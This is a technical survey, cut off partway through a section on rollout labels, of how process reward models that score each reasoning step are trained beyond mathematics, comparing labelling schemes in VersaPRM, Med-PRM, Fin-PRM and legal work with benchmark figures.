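# Training process reward models for many fields with automatically generated step labels

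## What process reward models do, and why those trained on mathematics help little in other fields

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model that scores each step of another language model's written reasoning. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several attempts at a question or to reward the model during training. They have trained most PRMs on mathematics problems, and these PRMs do little better than simply taking the most common answer when the questions are about law, history or philosophy. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to build PRMs that work across many fields. Experts who can check legal or medical reasoning line by line are expensive, so these groups use language models or programs to produce the training labels.

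### Solutions, steps and labels

A language model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers a hard question. The reasoning and answer together are a solution (research papers say "chain of thought"), and the model that wrote them is the generator. A step is one piece of the solution, in practice a paragraph. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) split the text at blank lines. A step label marks one step as correct or incorrect.

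*ContextPRM* (2025) gives the example of a question about which vitamin the body needs for the beta-oxidation of fatty acids. The right answer is riboflavin. In four steps, one generated solution describes beta-oxidation accurately, states that biotin is a crucial cofactor, concludes that biotin is essential, and answers "biotin". The first step should be labeled "correct" and the second "incorrect". The last two are harder to label because they follow logically from a false premise. Most training schemes avoid this problem by assuming that every step after the first error is also wrong, and by training only on the steps up to and including that error.

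An outcome reward model (ORM) reads the whole solution, including its steps, but returns only one score. Its training data has one label per solution, based only on whether the final answer is right, so a solution with a wrong step can still be labelled good. In *MedPRMBench*, a benchmark of clinical reasoning, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) show a solution that invents a laboratory result at its fifth step, relies on it later, and still arrives at the correct diagnosis of immature teratoma. A PRM's training data would mark the fifth step as bad.

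Both kinds of model come in a discriminative and a generative form, and Lee and colleagues define all four in one notation. A discriminative model outputs a number directly. Let $z_t$ be the label of step $t$ (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), and let $r_t$ be the score, between 0 and 1, that the PRM gives after reading the question and the first $t$ steps. Training a discriminative PRM minimises

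$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\big[z_t \log r_t + (1-z_t)\log(1-r_t)\big],$$

where $T$ is the position of the first incorrect step, or of the last step if the solution has no error. The loss is small when the model gives high scores to correct steps and a low score to the first bad one. For a discriminative ORM the sum shrinks to a single term, with the correctness of the final answer as the label.

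A generative model first writes out a check of the solution and then a verdict. Its score is the probability it assigns to a positive verdict,

$$\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes})+p(\text{No})},$$

averaged over several sampled checks. A generative ORM checks the solution as a whole and gives one verdict. A generative PRM gives a verdict on each step, stops at the first step it judges wrong, and closes with a verdict on the solution. Since nobody has a stock of correct written checks to train on, developers sample them from a strong language model and keep only those whose verdicts agree with the known labels, a procedure known as consensus filtering. All this writing costs time. Lee and colleagues measured about 0.03 seconds per solution for a generative PRM and 0.06 for a generative ORM, against 0.0005 for either discriminative model.

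### Where step labels come from

Step labels come from three sources, the oldest being human annotators. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a large set of mathematics solutions in which annotators marked each step as good, neutral or bad. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, point out that annotators qualified by agreeing with expert labels a little over 75% of the time, so up to a quarter of the marks could be wrong.

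Rollouts provide step labels without annotators. Math-Shepherd (Wang et al., 2024) cuts a solution off after each step, has a language model finish it several times, and rates the step by the share of completions that reach the known right answer (the reference answer). The remaining source of labels is a language model that reads the solution and identifies the first bad step. It is sometimes given the reference answer.

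PRM800K and Math-Shepherd both consist entirely of mathematics, partly for convenience. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes, about reasoning models generally, that a program can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution, but many other tasks can't be checked this way.

### From step scores to a chosen answer

To choose among solutions, one first needs a single score for each. The usual choice is minimum aggregation, which gives a solution the score of its worst step. For a solution $S$ with step scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$,

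$$m(S)=\min_{1\le i\le k} r_i .$$

A solution can be scored by its lowest step score, since one bad step is enough to invalidate an argument. The average or the last step's score can also be used. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, found that the minimum worked best for their model, while Lee and colleagues found only marginal differences between the methods.

Now suppose the generator has written $N$ solutions $S_1,\dots,S_N$ with final answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$. Majority voting needs no reward model at all. It returns the most frequent answer,

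$$\hat a_{\text{MV}}=\arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[a_j=a],$$

where $\mathbf 1[a_j=a]$ is 1 if solution $j$ gives the answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. Weighted majority voting counts each vote in proportion to the solution's score:

$$\hat a_{\text{WMV}}=\arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[a_j=a]\; m(S_j).$$

Best-of-N ignores the votes and returns the answer of the top-scoring solution:

$$\hat a_{\text{BoN}}=a_{j^*},\qquad j^*=\arg\max_j\, m(S_j).$$

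Suppose five solutions have the answers A, A, A, B and B, and their minimum step scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. Majority voting picks A, by three votes to two. Weighted majority voting picks B, because the scores for B add up to 1.7 and those for A to only 0.7. Best-of-N also picks B, because the solution with the highest score, 0.9, has that answer.

A bad PRM affects weighted majority voting and best-of-N differently. If its scores were pure noise, weighted voting would mostly give the same answers as ordinary majority voting, since every answer's votes would have about the same average weight. Best-of-N would pick a solution at random and lose the benefit of having sampled many. A PRM whose scores contain no useful information about a field should therefore give a gain near zero under weighted voting. Even a competent PRM can be better for weighting votes than for picking a single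 solution. Zheng and colleagues tested a PRM trained on medical reasoning on two medical question sets, using three generators and 64 solutions per question. Weighted voting beat majority voting in all six combinations, by 0.24 to 1.10 points, but best-of-N did worse than majority voting in five.

### Mathematics PRMs on fourteen fields

Most of what researchers know about PRMs outside mathematics comes from one test set, which Zeng and colleagues built from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level multiple-choice questions with up to ten options each, in 14 fields. They sampled 150 questions per field and removed 41 duplicates, 23 of them in biology, leaving 2,059. (*ContextPRM* reuses the set but gives the total as 2,063, a difference too small to matter.) For every question they generated 128 solutions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that is now well behind the state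 of the art. Lee and colleagues also evaluate on 128 solutions per MMLU-Pro question from the same model. This makes results easier to compare across papers, but it also means that they all reflect the peculiarities of one weak generator. When Zeng and colleagues repeated their comparison with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, they found similar trends.

The table shows how two mathematics PRMs performed with 16 solutions per question, using weighted majority voting and minimum aggregation. Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM was trained on the human labels of PRM800K, and Math-Shepherd was trained on rollout labels.

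| Field | Majority voting (% correct) | Gain with Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM (points) | Gain with Math-Shepherd (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | +4.80 | +1.73 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +2.94 | +3.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +2.00 | +1.46 |
| Engineering | 51.67 | +1.46 | −0.60 |
| Computer science | 55.80 | +0.33 | +0.27 |
| Business | 61.34 | +1.68 | +0.87 |
| Psychology | 61.60 | +0.67 | −0.13 |
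| Other | 55.53 | +0.54 | −0.06 |
| Economics | 62.00 | +0.53 | +0.33 |
| Law | 35.93 | +0.35 | +1.31 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | +0.34 | −0.13 |
| Biology | 75.38 | +0.31 | 0.00 |
| History | 49.20 | +0.20 | +0.67 |
| Health | 63.36 | +0.14 | +0.57 |

The benefit is generally smaller in fields less related to mathematics, but there are exceptions. The MMLU-Pro studies count chemistry, computer science, engineering and physics as math-adjacent, but not business. Yet business gains more from the Qwen model than engineering or computer science does, perhaps because many business questions involve calculation.

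The table has no error bars, so the single-field results call for some caution. With 150 questions, one question changes accuracy by two thirds of a point, so the Qwen model's gain in history is less than a third of a question. (Fractions are possible presumably because the accuracies average over several draws of 16 solutions from the 128.) Math-Shepherd's 1.31-point gain in law is about two questions out of 145. A PRM's lead in law or history is therefore weak evidence that it is better in that field.

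The pooled figures are more reliable. Across the 1,309 questions in the nine fields that are neither mathematics nor math-adjacent, Zeng and colleagues report gains of 0.40 points for the Qwen model and 0.45 for Math-Shepherd, or five to six questions. Three more mathematics PRMs in the same comparison gained between 0.10 and 0.86 points. Under best-of-N, the open-source mathematics PRMs did not beat majority voting in any field outside mathematics, including the math-adjacent ones. Uninformative scores would produce roughly the same result.

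VersaPRM, the multi-field model that the same paper introduces, gained 7.93 points in law from the same pool of solutions, so a lack of good solutions does not explain why models trained on mathematics help little there.

### Which Qwen model, and which number

The abstract of *VersaPRM* reports a 1.3% gain in law for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, but the paper's table lists 0.35 points for that model and 1.31 for Math-Shepherd. Someone probably copied the number from the wrong column. The error remains in the abstract of the final version, which Zeng and colleagues published at the ICML conference in July 2025. It overstates the Qwen model's gain but doesn't change the conclusion, since both numbers are far below VersaPRM's 7.9.

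According to the paper's appendix, the Qwen PRM in the test is Qwen-2.5-Math-7B-Instruct trained on PRM800K. The paper credits it to *ProcessBench* (2024), which introduced a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions. It is easily confused with a clearly stronger model that the Qwen team at Alibaba released in January 2025 under almost the same name, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes two sizes of this later model, with 7 and 72 billion parameters.

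On ProcessBench, a model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or say that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them, so a model cannot do well by approving everything. The model trained on PRM800K scores 56.5, the new 7B model 73.5 and the 72B model 78.3. The table above therefore understates how well mathematics PRMs could perform in mathematics by the time the paper came out.

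The stronger model would probably not have done much better in law or history. *ContextPRM* cites the January 2025 paper for its Qwen baseline and reports that, on the same test set, mathematics PRMs give a gain of about 0.5 points across the nine distant fields.

Pisano and Navigli compared the old and new 7B models on MR-Ben, which also tests whether a model can find the first wrong step but covers several fields. The PRM800K-trained model has an F1 of 47.7 in mathematics and averages 21.4 over biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic. The newer model has 55.5 in mathematics and averages 28.2 over the other fields. Better training on mathematics raised the first score by 7.8 points and the second by 6.8, so the gap between them barely changed.

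Results on science questions are more hopeful, mainly for the larger model. Zhang and colleagues ran best-of-N with eight solutions per question on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Majority voting answered 73.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 70.9% for the PRM800K-trained model, 74.5% for the new 7B model and 81.1% for the 72B model. Some of what a PRM needs outside pure mathematics may be knowledge, which a larger model has more of.

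### Missing fields or misleading labels

Two main factors could explain why mathematics PRMs perform so poorly in other fields. The first is domain coverage: the training data contain no labelled steps from law or medicine, so the model never learns what an error looks like there. The second is the labelling scheme, meaning who or what assigns the labels, with what information, and what a label means. If the second explanation is right, the labels train the model to detect something useful in mathematics but of little use elsewhere, and adding more fields with the same sort of labels would help less than one might hope.

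Results from medicine suggest that a PRM's training data should cover the kinds of errors that occur in the field where it is used. The clinical errors in *MedPRMBench* include skipped safety checks and incomplete lists of possible diagnoses, which have no obvious counterpart in algebra. The best mathematics PRM in the comparison caught 31.7% of the erroneous steps, while a PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on 6,870 medical questions, starting from the general-purpose model Qwen3-8B, caught 75.7%.

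The reverse test, from medicine to mathematics, gives the coverage explanation less support. That medical PRM was trained without any step labels from mathematics, yet it scored 55.3 on ProcessBench, close to the 56.5 of the Qwen model trained on PRM800K. The same base model scored 10.8 before the medical training. So training on step labels from one field can improve a model's ability to judge steps in another. How well this works seems to depend on what the base model already knows, because a Llama model with the same medical training reached only 25.2 on ProcessBench, despite doing slightly better on the medical benchmark.

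Some PRMs trained only on mathematics perform very differently from one another in other fields, and the lack of those fields in their training data cannot explain why. Pisano and Navigli trained one PRM on PRM800K and another on Math-Shepherd's data, using the same base model and type of loss. Outside mathematics, the first averages 27.6 on MR-Ben and the second 4.6. This suggests that the labels matter but does not establish it, because the datasets also differ in other ways.

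A tighter comparison is between two PRMs trained only on mathematics data from PRM800K. One learned from a version that merges "neutral" steps with good ones, and it averaged 21.4 outside mathematics. The other was trained with the three grades kept separate, learned to predict them as numbers, and averaged 27.6. Their scores in mathematics were nearly the same (47.7 and 47.5). The models differed in loss function as well as labels, but changing how a model learns from human marks was evidently enough to affect its scores outside mathematics.

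Rollout labels can mark a false step as correct, because they record only whether a step can still lead to the right answer. *ContextPRM* criticizes both rollout and human labels on the grounds that judging a step in isolation takes knowledge of the field, so a model trained to do this in mathematics acquires mathematical knowledge. It argues that judging whether a step follows from the one before it is much the same task in any subject. The biotin example shows the limit of this argument. "Biotin is a crucial cofactor" is factually wrong, and a model that does not know the biochemistry cannot detect the error by checking logical flow.

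The two explanations predict different results, though both could be true. If coverage matters, adding fields under the same labelling scheme should produce gains, and a mixed training set should beat a mathematics-only set of the same size. If labels matter, relabelling the same solutions should produce gains without adding any fields. VersaPRM's lead over the mathematics PRMs cannot separate the two explanations, because its training differed from theirs in several ways at once: it added 13 fields, took its labels from a language-model judge that could see the reference answer, and used questions from the same benchmark as the test.

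## Labelling steps with a language model that is given the answer or reference texts

The simplest way to label reasoning steps in many fields is to give a large language model the correct answer and have it judge each step. VersaPRM labels its training data this way. Later work in medicine and finance also gives the model reference texts, so that it can look up facts as well as compare results.

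### From 5,750 questions to 487,380 labelled steps

Zeng and colleagues drew up to 500 questions from each of MMLU-Pro's 14 fields, 5,750 in all, and kept them separate from the test questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also wrote the test solutions, wrote 16 solutions per question. Its prompt contained five worked examples with blank lines between the steps, so its solutions were already divided into steps. Zeng and colleagues then removed solutions longer than 2,048 tokens (word fragments) and those whose final answer a program could not extract, which left 84,098 of the 92,000 solutions.

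The labeller was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. For each solution it received the question, the reference answer and the numbered steps. It reasoned through the steps in writing and returned the number of the earliest BAD step, or −1 if it found none. The instructions define three grades, modelled on those of PRM800K:

- A GOOD step is correct and easy to verify, fits what came before it, and heads in a reasonable direction, even if that direction later proves wrong.
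- An OK step is correct but redundant, or makes little progress.
- A BAD step is incorrect, hard to verify, off-topic, or leads to a dead end. "Incorrect" here includes contradicting the reference answer.

The PRM's training labels don't distinguish GOOD from OK. Every step before the first BAD one gets the label 1, the first BAD step gets −1, and later steps are discarded, as in most training schemes.

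The labeller found no error in 36,935 solutions and at least one in 47,163. Each faulty solution keeps exactly one incorrect step, so the data contain 47,163 incorrect steps and 440,217 correct ones, a ratio of about one to nine.

*ContextPRM* reprints a law question from MMLU-Pro with several generated solutions, and the example shows how the procedure labels a piece of reasoning. In the question, a football fan gets into an argument with three friends in a queue. One of them punches him and a fight breaks out. Then one of the three hits him over the head with a bottle, but he does not know which. The question is whether he can recover damages for the head injury from the man who threw the punch. The reference answer, G, is that he can, because that man and the others were acting in concert.

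One four-step solution restates the question, observes that the fan cannot prove that the puncher swung the bottle, concludes that the fan therefore cannot recover damages, and answers H (no, for lack of proof). *ContextPRM* places the first error at the second step, because that step assumes that liability requires direct causation. If the labeller agrees, the training data will include the first step, labelled correct, and the second, labelled incorrect, but not the last two.

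But the second step is literally true, because the fan can't prove who hit him. The legal error comes with the "therefore" in the third step, and a careful labeller could reasonably have stopped there instead. Labelling the second step as wrong teaches the PRM to penalise a true statement. Another solution to the same question is unambiguous because its first sentence contains the whole mistake, saying that the fan cannot win because he cannot identify his attacker. Only that step is kept, with the label −1.

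### How often people agreed with the labels

Zeng and colleagues picked 30 questions at random and, for each, checked by hand one solution labelled as fully correct and two labelled as faulty. They agreed with the labeller on 25 of the 30 solutions labelled correct (83%) and 42 of the 60 labelled faulty (70%).

The sample has two faulty solutions for every correct one, while the full dataset is more evenly split, so an estimate for the whole has to weight the two rates by their shares:

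$$\frac{36{,}935}{84{,}098}\times 0.83+\frac{47{,}163}{84{,}098}\times 0.70\approx 0.76 .$$

Zeng and colleagues round this to about 75%, but given sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 67% to 85%. They compare it with roughly 80% for PRM800K, a figure from a GitHub discussion thread, so the claim that the automatic labels are about as good as human ones is based on two rough estimates. The percentage also counts whole solutions, and most of the steps in a solution may be labelled correctly even when the labeller and the checker disagree about the solution.

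They then repeated the labelling with a simpler prompt that omitted the grade definitions and the reference answer. Agreement fell from 83% to 7% on the solutions originally labelled correct, and from 70% to 62% on those labelled faulty.

A single change in behaviour could explain both drops, though they look very different. The checkers had accepted 25 of the 30 "correct" solutions. If the new labels matched their judgment on only two of the 30, the labeller must have found fault with at least 23 of those 25. A labeller that finds fault with nearly everything will still do passably on solutions that are faulty, so the 62% doesn't show that it could still locate errors.

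Zeng and colleagues removed the definitions and the answer together, so we can't tell which mattered more. They stress the value of the answer, but the missing definitions may well account for much of the collapse. Without an OK grade, a labeller asked to look for errors might flag every redundant sentence. The missing answer alone could hardly make it reject so many sound solutions, since a 70-billion-parameter model can work out many of the answers itself. Two more runs, one without the definitions and one without the answer, would have settled this.

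### What the reference answer does to a label

In the football case, the correct answer, option G, names the doctrine that the solution overlooks, acting in concert. A labeller with only weak knowledge of tort law can work backwards from G to the place where the reasoning went wrong. Similarly, in the vitamin question, a labeller told that the answer is riboflavin can easily pick out the claim that biotin is essential. This is the best argument for showing the labeller the answer, especially in fields where its knowledge is weaker than in mathematics.

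The answer can also take over the label. Let $A$ be 1 if the final answer is right and $B$ be 1 if the solution has no BAD step. A step that contradicts the reference answer counts as BAD, and a solution with a wrong answer has at least one such step, namely the one that states the answer. So a labeller that follows its instructions guarantees

$$B\le A .$$

For solutions with wrong answers, the step labels can then add only the position of the error to an outcome label. If the labeller cannot find a real mistake and marks the last step instead, the labels add almost nothing. *ContextPRM* relabelled the same solutions using a stricter definition, which usually moved the first error to an earlier step.

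For example, a biology question in the same collection asks which characteristic ecologists would predict for an early-successional plant community, the first plants to colonise disturbed ground. The reference answer is a high ratio of primary production to standing biomass. One solution states that such communities have few species and are dominated by fast-growing "r-selected" species, which produce many seeds and live short lives. It then picks the option "high frequency of r-selected species". Most ecologists would find little wrong with this reasoning or the final choice. *ContextPRM* describes the opening step as factually correct and counts it as an error only because it leads away from the reference answer. VersaPRM's rules would also require a labeller to mark at least one step BAD, and that label would reflect the answer key more than any flaw in the reasoning.

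Some questions leave no room for reasoning. For example, one philosophy question asks what, according to a writer named Shapiro, long-term studies of illegal drug use have confirmed. The generated solutions only assert one of the options and repeat its letter. Anyone who has not read Shapiro can mark that assertion only by checking the answer key, so a step label on this question is effectively an outcome label.

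Step labels could be most useful when a faulty solution happens to reach the right answer. But a labeller may judge the earlier steps more leniently if it sees that the final answer is right. The five disagreements among the 30 "correct" solutions in the manual check are consistent with this, though Zeng and colleagues don't describe them. They also don't report how many of the 47,163 faulty solutions ended in a right answer, which would show how often the labeller rejected a solution that a plain comparison of answers would have accepted.

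### A 70-billion-parameter teacher

VersaPRM has 8 billion parameters and its labeller has 70 billion, so training passes some of the larger model's knowledge and judgment to the smaller one. This could account for part of VersaPRM's lead over the mathematics PRMs. Zeng and colleagues don't report results with an 8B labeller, which would have made a cleaner experiment. They also don't report how well the 70B model scores the test solutions directly, which would have shown how much of its ability the small PRM had picked up.

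Each faulty solution gives the PRM only one negative label and no explanation, which limits what it can learn. The PRM is also trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model that wrote the solutions, so when that model invents a fact because it doesn't know the real one, the PRM starts out with the same gap. *ContextPRM* reports that VersaPRM gave scores of 0.98 and 0.89 to the second and third steps of the football solution above, and 0.98 to the false claim about biotin. These failures were selected to make a point, so they don't show how often VersaPRM fails. They do show that a PRM trained on labels made with an answer key can still miss errors when it has to judge a new solution without one.

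### Adding 73,829 artificial errors

Zeng and colleagues also tried to create bad steps on purpose. They gave the 70B Llama model correct solutions and asked it to rewrite one step so that it contained a believable mistake. Each prompt offered two error types, drawn at random from a list of five: a contradiction of earlier steps, an irrelevant remark, a factual error, a false assumption about the question, and a misreading of the information in it. The random draw kept the model from defaulting to the same kind of error every time. The model also had to explain why the new step was wrong.

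This produced 73,829 incorrect steps, almost exactly two for each fully correct solution. The method is attractive because the position of each error is known from the start, so no labeller has to search for it, and the label doesn't depend on the solution's final answer.

The additional data made little difference. The paper's main text reports no significant improvement, though an appendix caption notes some further gain under weighted majority voting in the fields far from mathematics. The final VersaPRM was trained without this data. The inserted errors would have raised the number of incorrect steps to more than two and a half times the original, so a shortage of bad examples probably wasn't limiting the model. Perhaps the errors were also too artificial, since a large model asked to write a plausible mistake may not produce the mistakes that an 8B model makes when it attempts a problem.

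### Medical steps and retrieved guidelines

If a labeller is limited mainly by what it knows, another remedy is to give it reference texts. In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) gave medical texts to the labeller and, unusually, also to the PRM.

Most of their questions came from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam. They used all 10,178 of its training questions and 500 from each of three other sets. A language model wrote 16 solutions per question, and they discarded solutions with fewer than three or more than nine steps. They also limited how many solutions with the right answer they kept for each question, so that easy questions would not fill the data with positive examples.

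For each question, a search model built for biomedical text retrieves the 100 best-matching passages from each of four collections: clinical guidelines, the reference work StatPearls, medical textbooks and a corpus on rare diseases. A companion model ranks the 400 passages and keeps the top 32. As much of this text as fits into 3,072 tokens goes before the question and the solution.

During training, the search query contains the question and a solution that reached the right answer. When the PRM is in use, nobody knows which solution is right, so the query contains a randomly chosen solution instead. The passages retrieved during training are therefore probably better targeted than those retrieved in use.

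Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labels the steps for about $20 in total. It reads the retrieved passages, the question, the reference answer and the solution, and gives each step a 1 or a 0. A step gets 0 if it is incoherent or has no basis in medical evidence. Unlike VersaPRM's labeller, it marks every step, including those after the first error. Even with the retrieved evidence, the labels here also depend heavily on the reference answer. An explanation that does not match it must get 0, and the published prompt introduces the material as "wrong solutions".

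One of the paper's examples concerns a 46-year-old woman with double vision, eye pain, weight loss and an enlarged thyroid. The first two steps of the solution correctly connect her bulging eyes with thyroid disease. The fifth attributes her eye symptoms to overactivity of the sympathetic nervous system, and the sixth picks the matching option. The right answer is a build-up of glycosaminoglycans (sugar-based molecules) in the eye socket. A retrieved passage explains that an overactive thyroid of any cause can produce retracted eyelids, but that double vision is a sign of the eye disease specific to Graves' disease. Gemini labelled the first two steps correct and the fifth and sixth incorrect, as the medical experts did. Rollout labels were close to zero even for the first two steps, because hardly any completions reached the right answer.

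To test the labels more broadly, Yun and colleagues had two senior medical students independently judge 180 steps from 30 solutions. A physician with four years of clinical experience reviewed their marks and settled disagreements. The retrieval-based labels had a correlation of 0.74 with the experts' marks on three easier questions and 0.71 on three hard ones, which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly less than 10% of the time. The two variants of rollout labels had correlations of 0.64 and 0.70 on the easier questions, but only 0.34 and 0.31 on the hard ones. If the labeller and the experts each accepted half of the steps, a correlation of 0.71 would correspond to agreement on about 86% of them.

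This audit is better than VersaPRM's because people with medical training checked the labels step by step, but it covers only six questions. It also doesn't include labels that Gemini made without the passages or without the answer. So it shows that a strong model labels medical steps fairly well when it has both, but not how much the retrieved passages contributed.

The next table gives the results on MedQA with four options per question and 64 solutions from each generator. The first column of numbers is the average accuracy of a single solution.

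| Generator | Single solution (%) | Majority voting (%) | Weighted majority voting (%) | Best-of-64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.79 | 74.86 | 78.24 | 76.98 |
| The same, fine-tuned on solutions Med-PRM ranked highly | 67.22 | 75.02 | 79.18 | 76.76 |
| UltraMedical-8B | 67.51 | 75.63 | 79.87 | 76.42 |
| Meerkat-8B | 66.65 | 76.04 | 80.35 | 79.95 |

The abstract reports improvements of up to 13.5% over base models, but most of that comes from sampling many solutions. In the table, Meerkat, a model specialised in medicine, gains 13.7 points, and plain majority voting already provides 9.4 of them. The PRM itself adds 3.4 to 4.3 points under weighted voting, which is still a solid result for an 8B model.

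On AgentClinic, a set of diagnostic cases without answer options, best-of-64 beat majority voting by 4.87 points on average. The gain was 8.33 points on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* but only 1.41 on cases adapted from MedQA.

Yun and colleagues also trained PRMs on rollout labels for medicine. Comparing these with Med-PRM is more informative than the headline figures about whether gains come from domain coverage or from better labels. With the ordinary Llama generator, majority voting averaged 70.03% over seven medical benchmarks. Best-of-64 averaged 67.49% and 68.99% with the two rollout-trained PRMs, and 72.39% with Med-PRM. A version trained on labels from a language-model judge without retrieval scored between the rollout-trained PRMs and the full Med-PRM. All of these PRMs were trained on medicine, so domain coverage cannot explain the differences between them.

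Part of the improvement over rollout labels may be medical knowledge passing from Gemini 2.0 Flash to the PRM, as with VersaPRM's 70B labeller. Gemini is a much stronger model than the 8B Llama, averaging 81.56% on the seven benchmarks by itself, against Llama's 64.76%. Adding retrieval also changes two things at once, since the passages go to both the labeller and, at test time, the PRM. Access to the passages at test time could improve the PRM even if its training labels had stayed the same.

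A later medical paper, *FaithMed* (2026), scores reasoning against written criteria based on the five stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear clinical question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the result. A medical expert reviews and edits the criteria once, and training then uses them to give step-level rewards. This takes far less expert time than marking each step, and the model also gets credit for looking up evidence itself.

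### Financial steps and the expert's explanation

In finance, *Fin-PRM* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses CFLUE, a Chinese benchmark of multiple-choice finance questions, each with an expert's explanation. Most question sets lack such explanations. VersaPRM's labelling instructions also mention a reference explanation, but the template that supplies the material for each question has no place for one.

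The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions. To find questions that require reasoning, Zhu and colleagues kept those that a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, answered correctly when it reasoned step by step and incorrectly when it did not. This left 3,000 solutions. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, then extracted financial terms and their definitions from the expert explanations, such as the price-to-book ratio, which compares a company's market price with its book value. These form a small knowledge base tied to the questions, so the method, unlike Med-PRM, does not search outside documents.

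Each step gets three scores between 0 and 1:

- Importance is the share of eight rollouts from that step that reach the right answer.
- Quality is a rating by Qwen3-235B of how logical, correct and useful the step is.
- Accuracy is the average of two yes-or-no checks by the same model. One asks whether the step makes valid progress towards the reference answer, and the other whether the knowledge base supports every claim in it.

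The label combines them in a weighted average in which higher scores get larger weights. With $r_1,r_2,r_3$ for the three scores,

$$r=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{3} e^{r_k}\,r_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{3} e^{r_k}},$$

and the step counts as correct if $r>0.5$. Zhu and colleagues argue that this emphasises the most informative signal. In fact it emphasises the most favourable one. Suppose no rollout from a step reaches the right answer (0), the quality rating is 0.9, and the step passes the progress check but fails the fact check (0.5). An ordinary average gives 0.47 and would mark the step as incorrect. The formula gives 0.59 and marks it as correct. So the fact check, the part of the method that is specific to finance, can't veto a false claim that sounds good. It can also penalise a true one, because a fact that the expert had no reason to mention is missing from the knowledge base.

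Fin-PRM also learns a label for the whole solution, which is positive if

$$r^{\text{out}}+1.5\,r^{\text{cover}}>1.25 .$$

Here $r^{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $r^{\text{cover}}$ is the share of the relevant financial concepts that the solution uses. The formula is meant to mark down right answers with thin reasoning, but a wrong answer still passes if the solution covers more than five sixths of the concepts.

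Zhu and colleagues report no human check of any of these labels, so the evidence for them is indirect. On 1,000 CFLUE test questions, using Fin-PRM to select the best of 16 answers beat majority voting by more than 5.1 points, while using the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM did worse than majority voting. A model trained with Fin-PRM providing part of the reward scored 3.3 points higher than one rewarded only for correct final answers.

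A third experiment gives weaker support for specialised training. Zhu and colleagues used different PRMs to select 1,000 solutions for fine-tuning a 7B model, which scored 45.3% on CFLUE beforehand. Fine-tuning on randomly selected solutions lowered the score to 43.8%. Selection with Fin-PRM raised it to 58.2%, but the 7B mathematics PRM raised it to 56.5% and the 72B one to 57.1%, so the mathematics PRMs produced most of the gain without any financial training data. This may be because picking good training examples from a large pool is easier than picking the one right answer to a question, or because much of financial reasoning is close enough to mathematics.

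The best-of-N result also depends on more than the step labels, because Fin-PRM ranks each solution by its average step score plus its whole-solution score. Ranking by step scores alone was consistently worse, and the best results came when the two parts had about equal weight.

### The nearest equivalents in law

Law seems well suited to the same method, because legal arguments are supposed to cite their authorities. The closest legal work includes some parts of this method.

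*LegalReasoner* (2025) trains a model to score each step in reasoning about court judgments. Its automatic labels rate a step on correctness, progressiveness and potential. Correctness means agreement with the facts of the case and with proper legal logic, so steps are checked against the case file, not a library of statutes or precedents. The final score is the lowest of the three ratings, and a step below a set threshold counts as an error. Using the lowest rating is the opposite of Fin-PRM's choice, and would give the financial step in the example above, with scores of 0, 0.9 and 0.5, a final score of 0.

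*LexReward* (2026) comes closer to checking steps against sources. Its language-model judge receives a legal text and the reasoning steps extracted from it, and must report any inference that the text's facts or legal grounds do not support. It also looks for missing steps and for conclusions that appear before their reasons. However, the judge can check the steps only against what that text contains.

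*Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) uses retrieval, but its process reward covers only one part of the task, which is how well the model identifies factors that affect sentencing, such as the amount of money at stake or the defendant's attitude to confessing.

*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) rewards a solution according to the share of its statute citations that match actual provisions. A program or language model first extracts the name, number and content of each cited statute. The reward applies to the reasoning as a whole, but one could use the same check to label the individual steps that contain citations. The check would catch invented statutes but not real ones that are irrelevant to the case.

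## Labelling steps by trying to finish the solution: rollouts and unit tests for code

Checking citations against a statute book covers only one kind of legal step. Code allows a much broader check, because anyone can run a finished program and see whether its output is right. Rollouts, which Math-Shepherd uses in mathematics, extend that check to unfinished work by trying to complete the solution from a given step. The method needs little knowledge of the field because nobody has to judge the step itself, but it does need a reliable way to tell whether a finished solution is right.

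### What a rollout label measures

Suppose a model completes the first $t$ steps of a solution $K$ times. Let $c_k$ be 1 if completion $k$ reaches the right result and 0 if it doesn't. The label can be the fraction of completions that succeed (a soft label), or it can record whether any of them succeeds (a hard label):

$$v_t=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_k,\qquad z_t=\max_{1\le k\le K}c_k .$$

If three of eight completions succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

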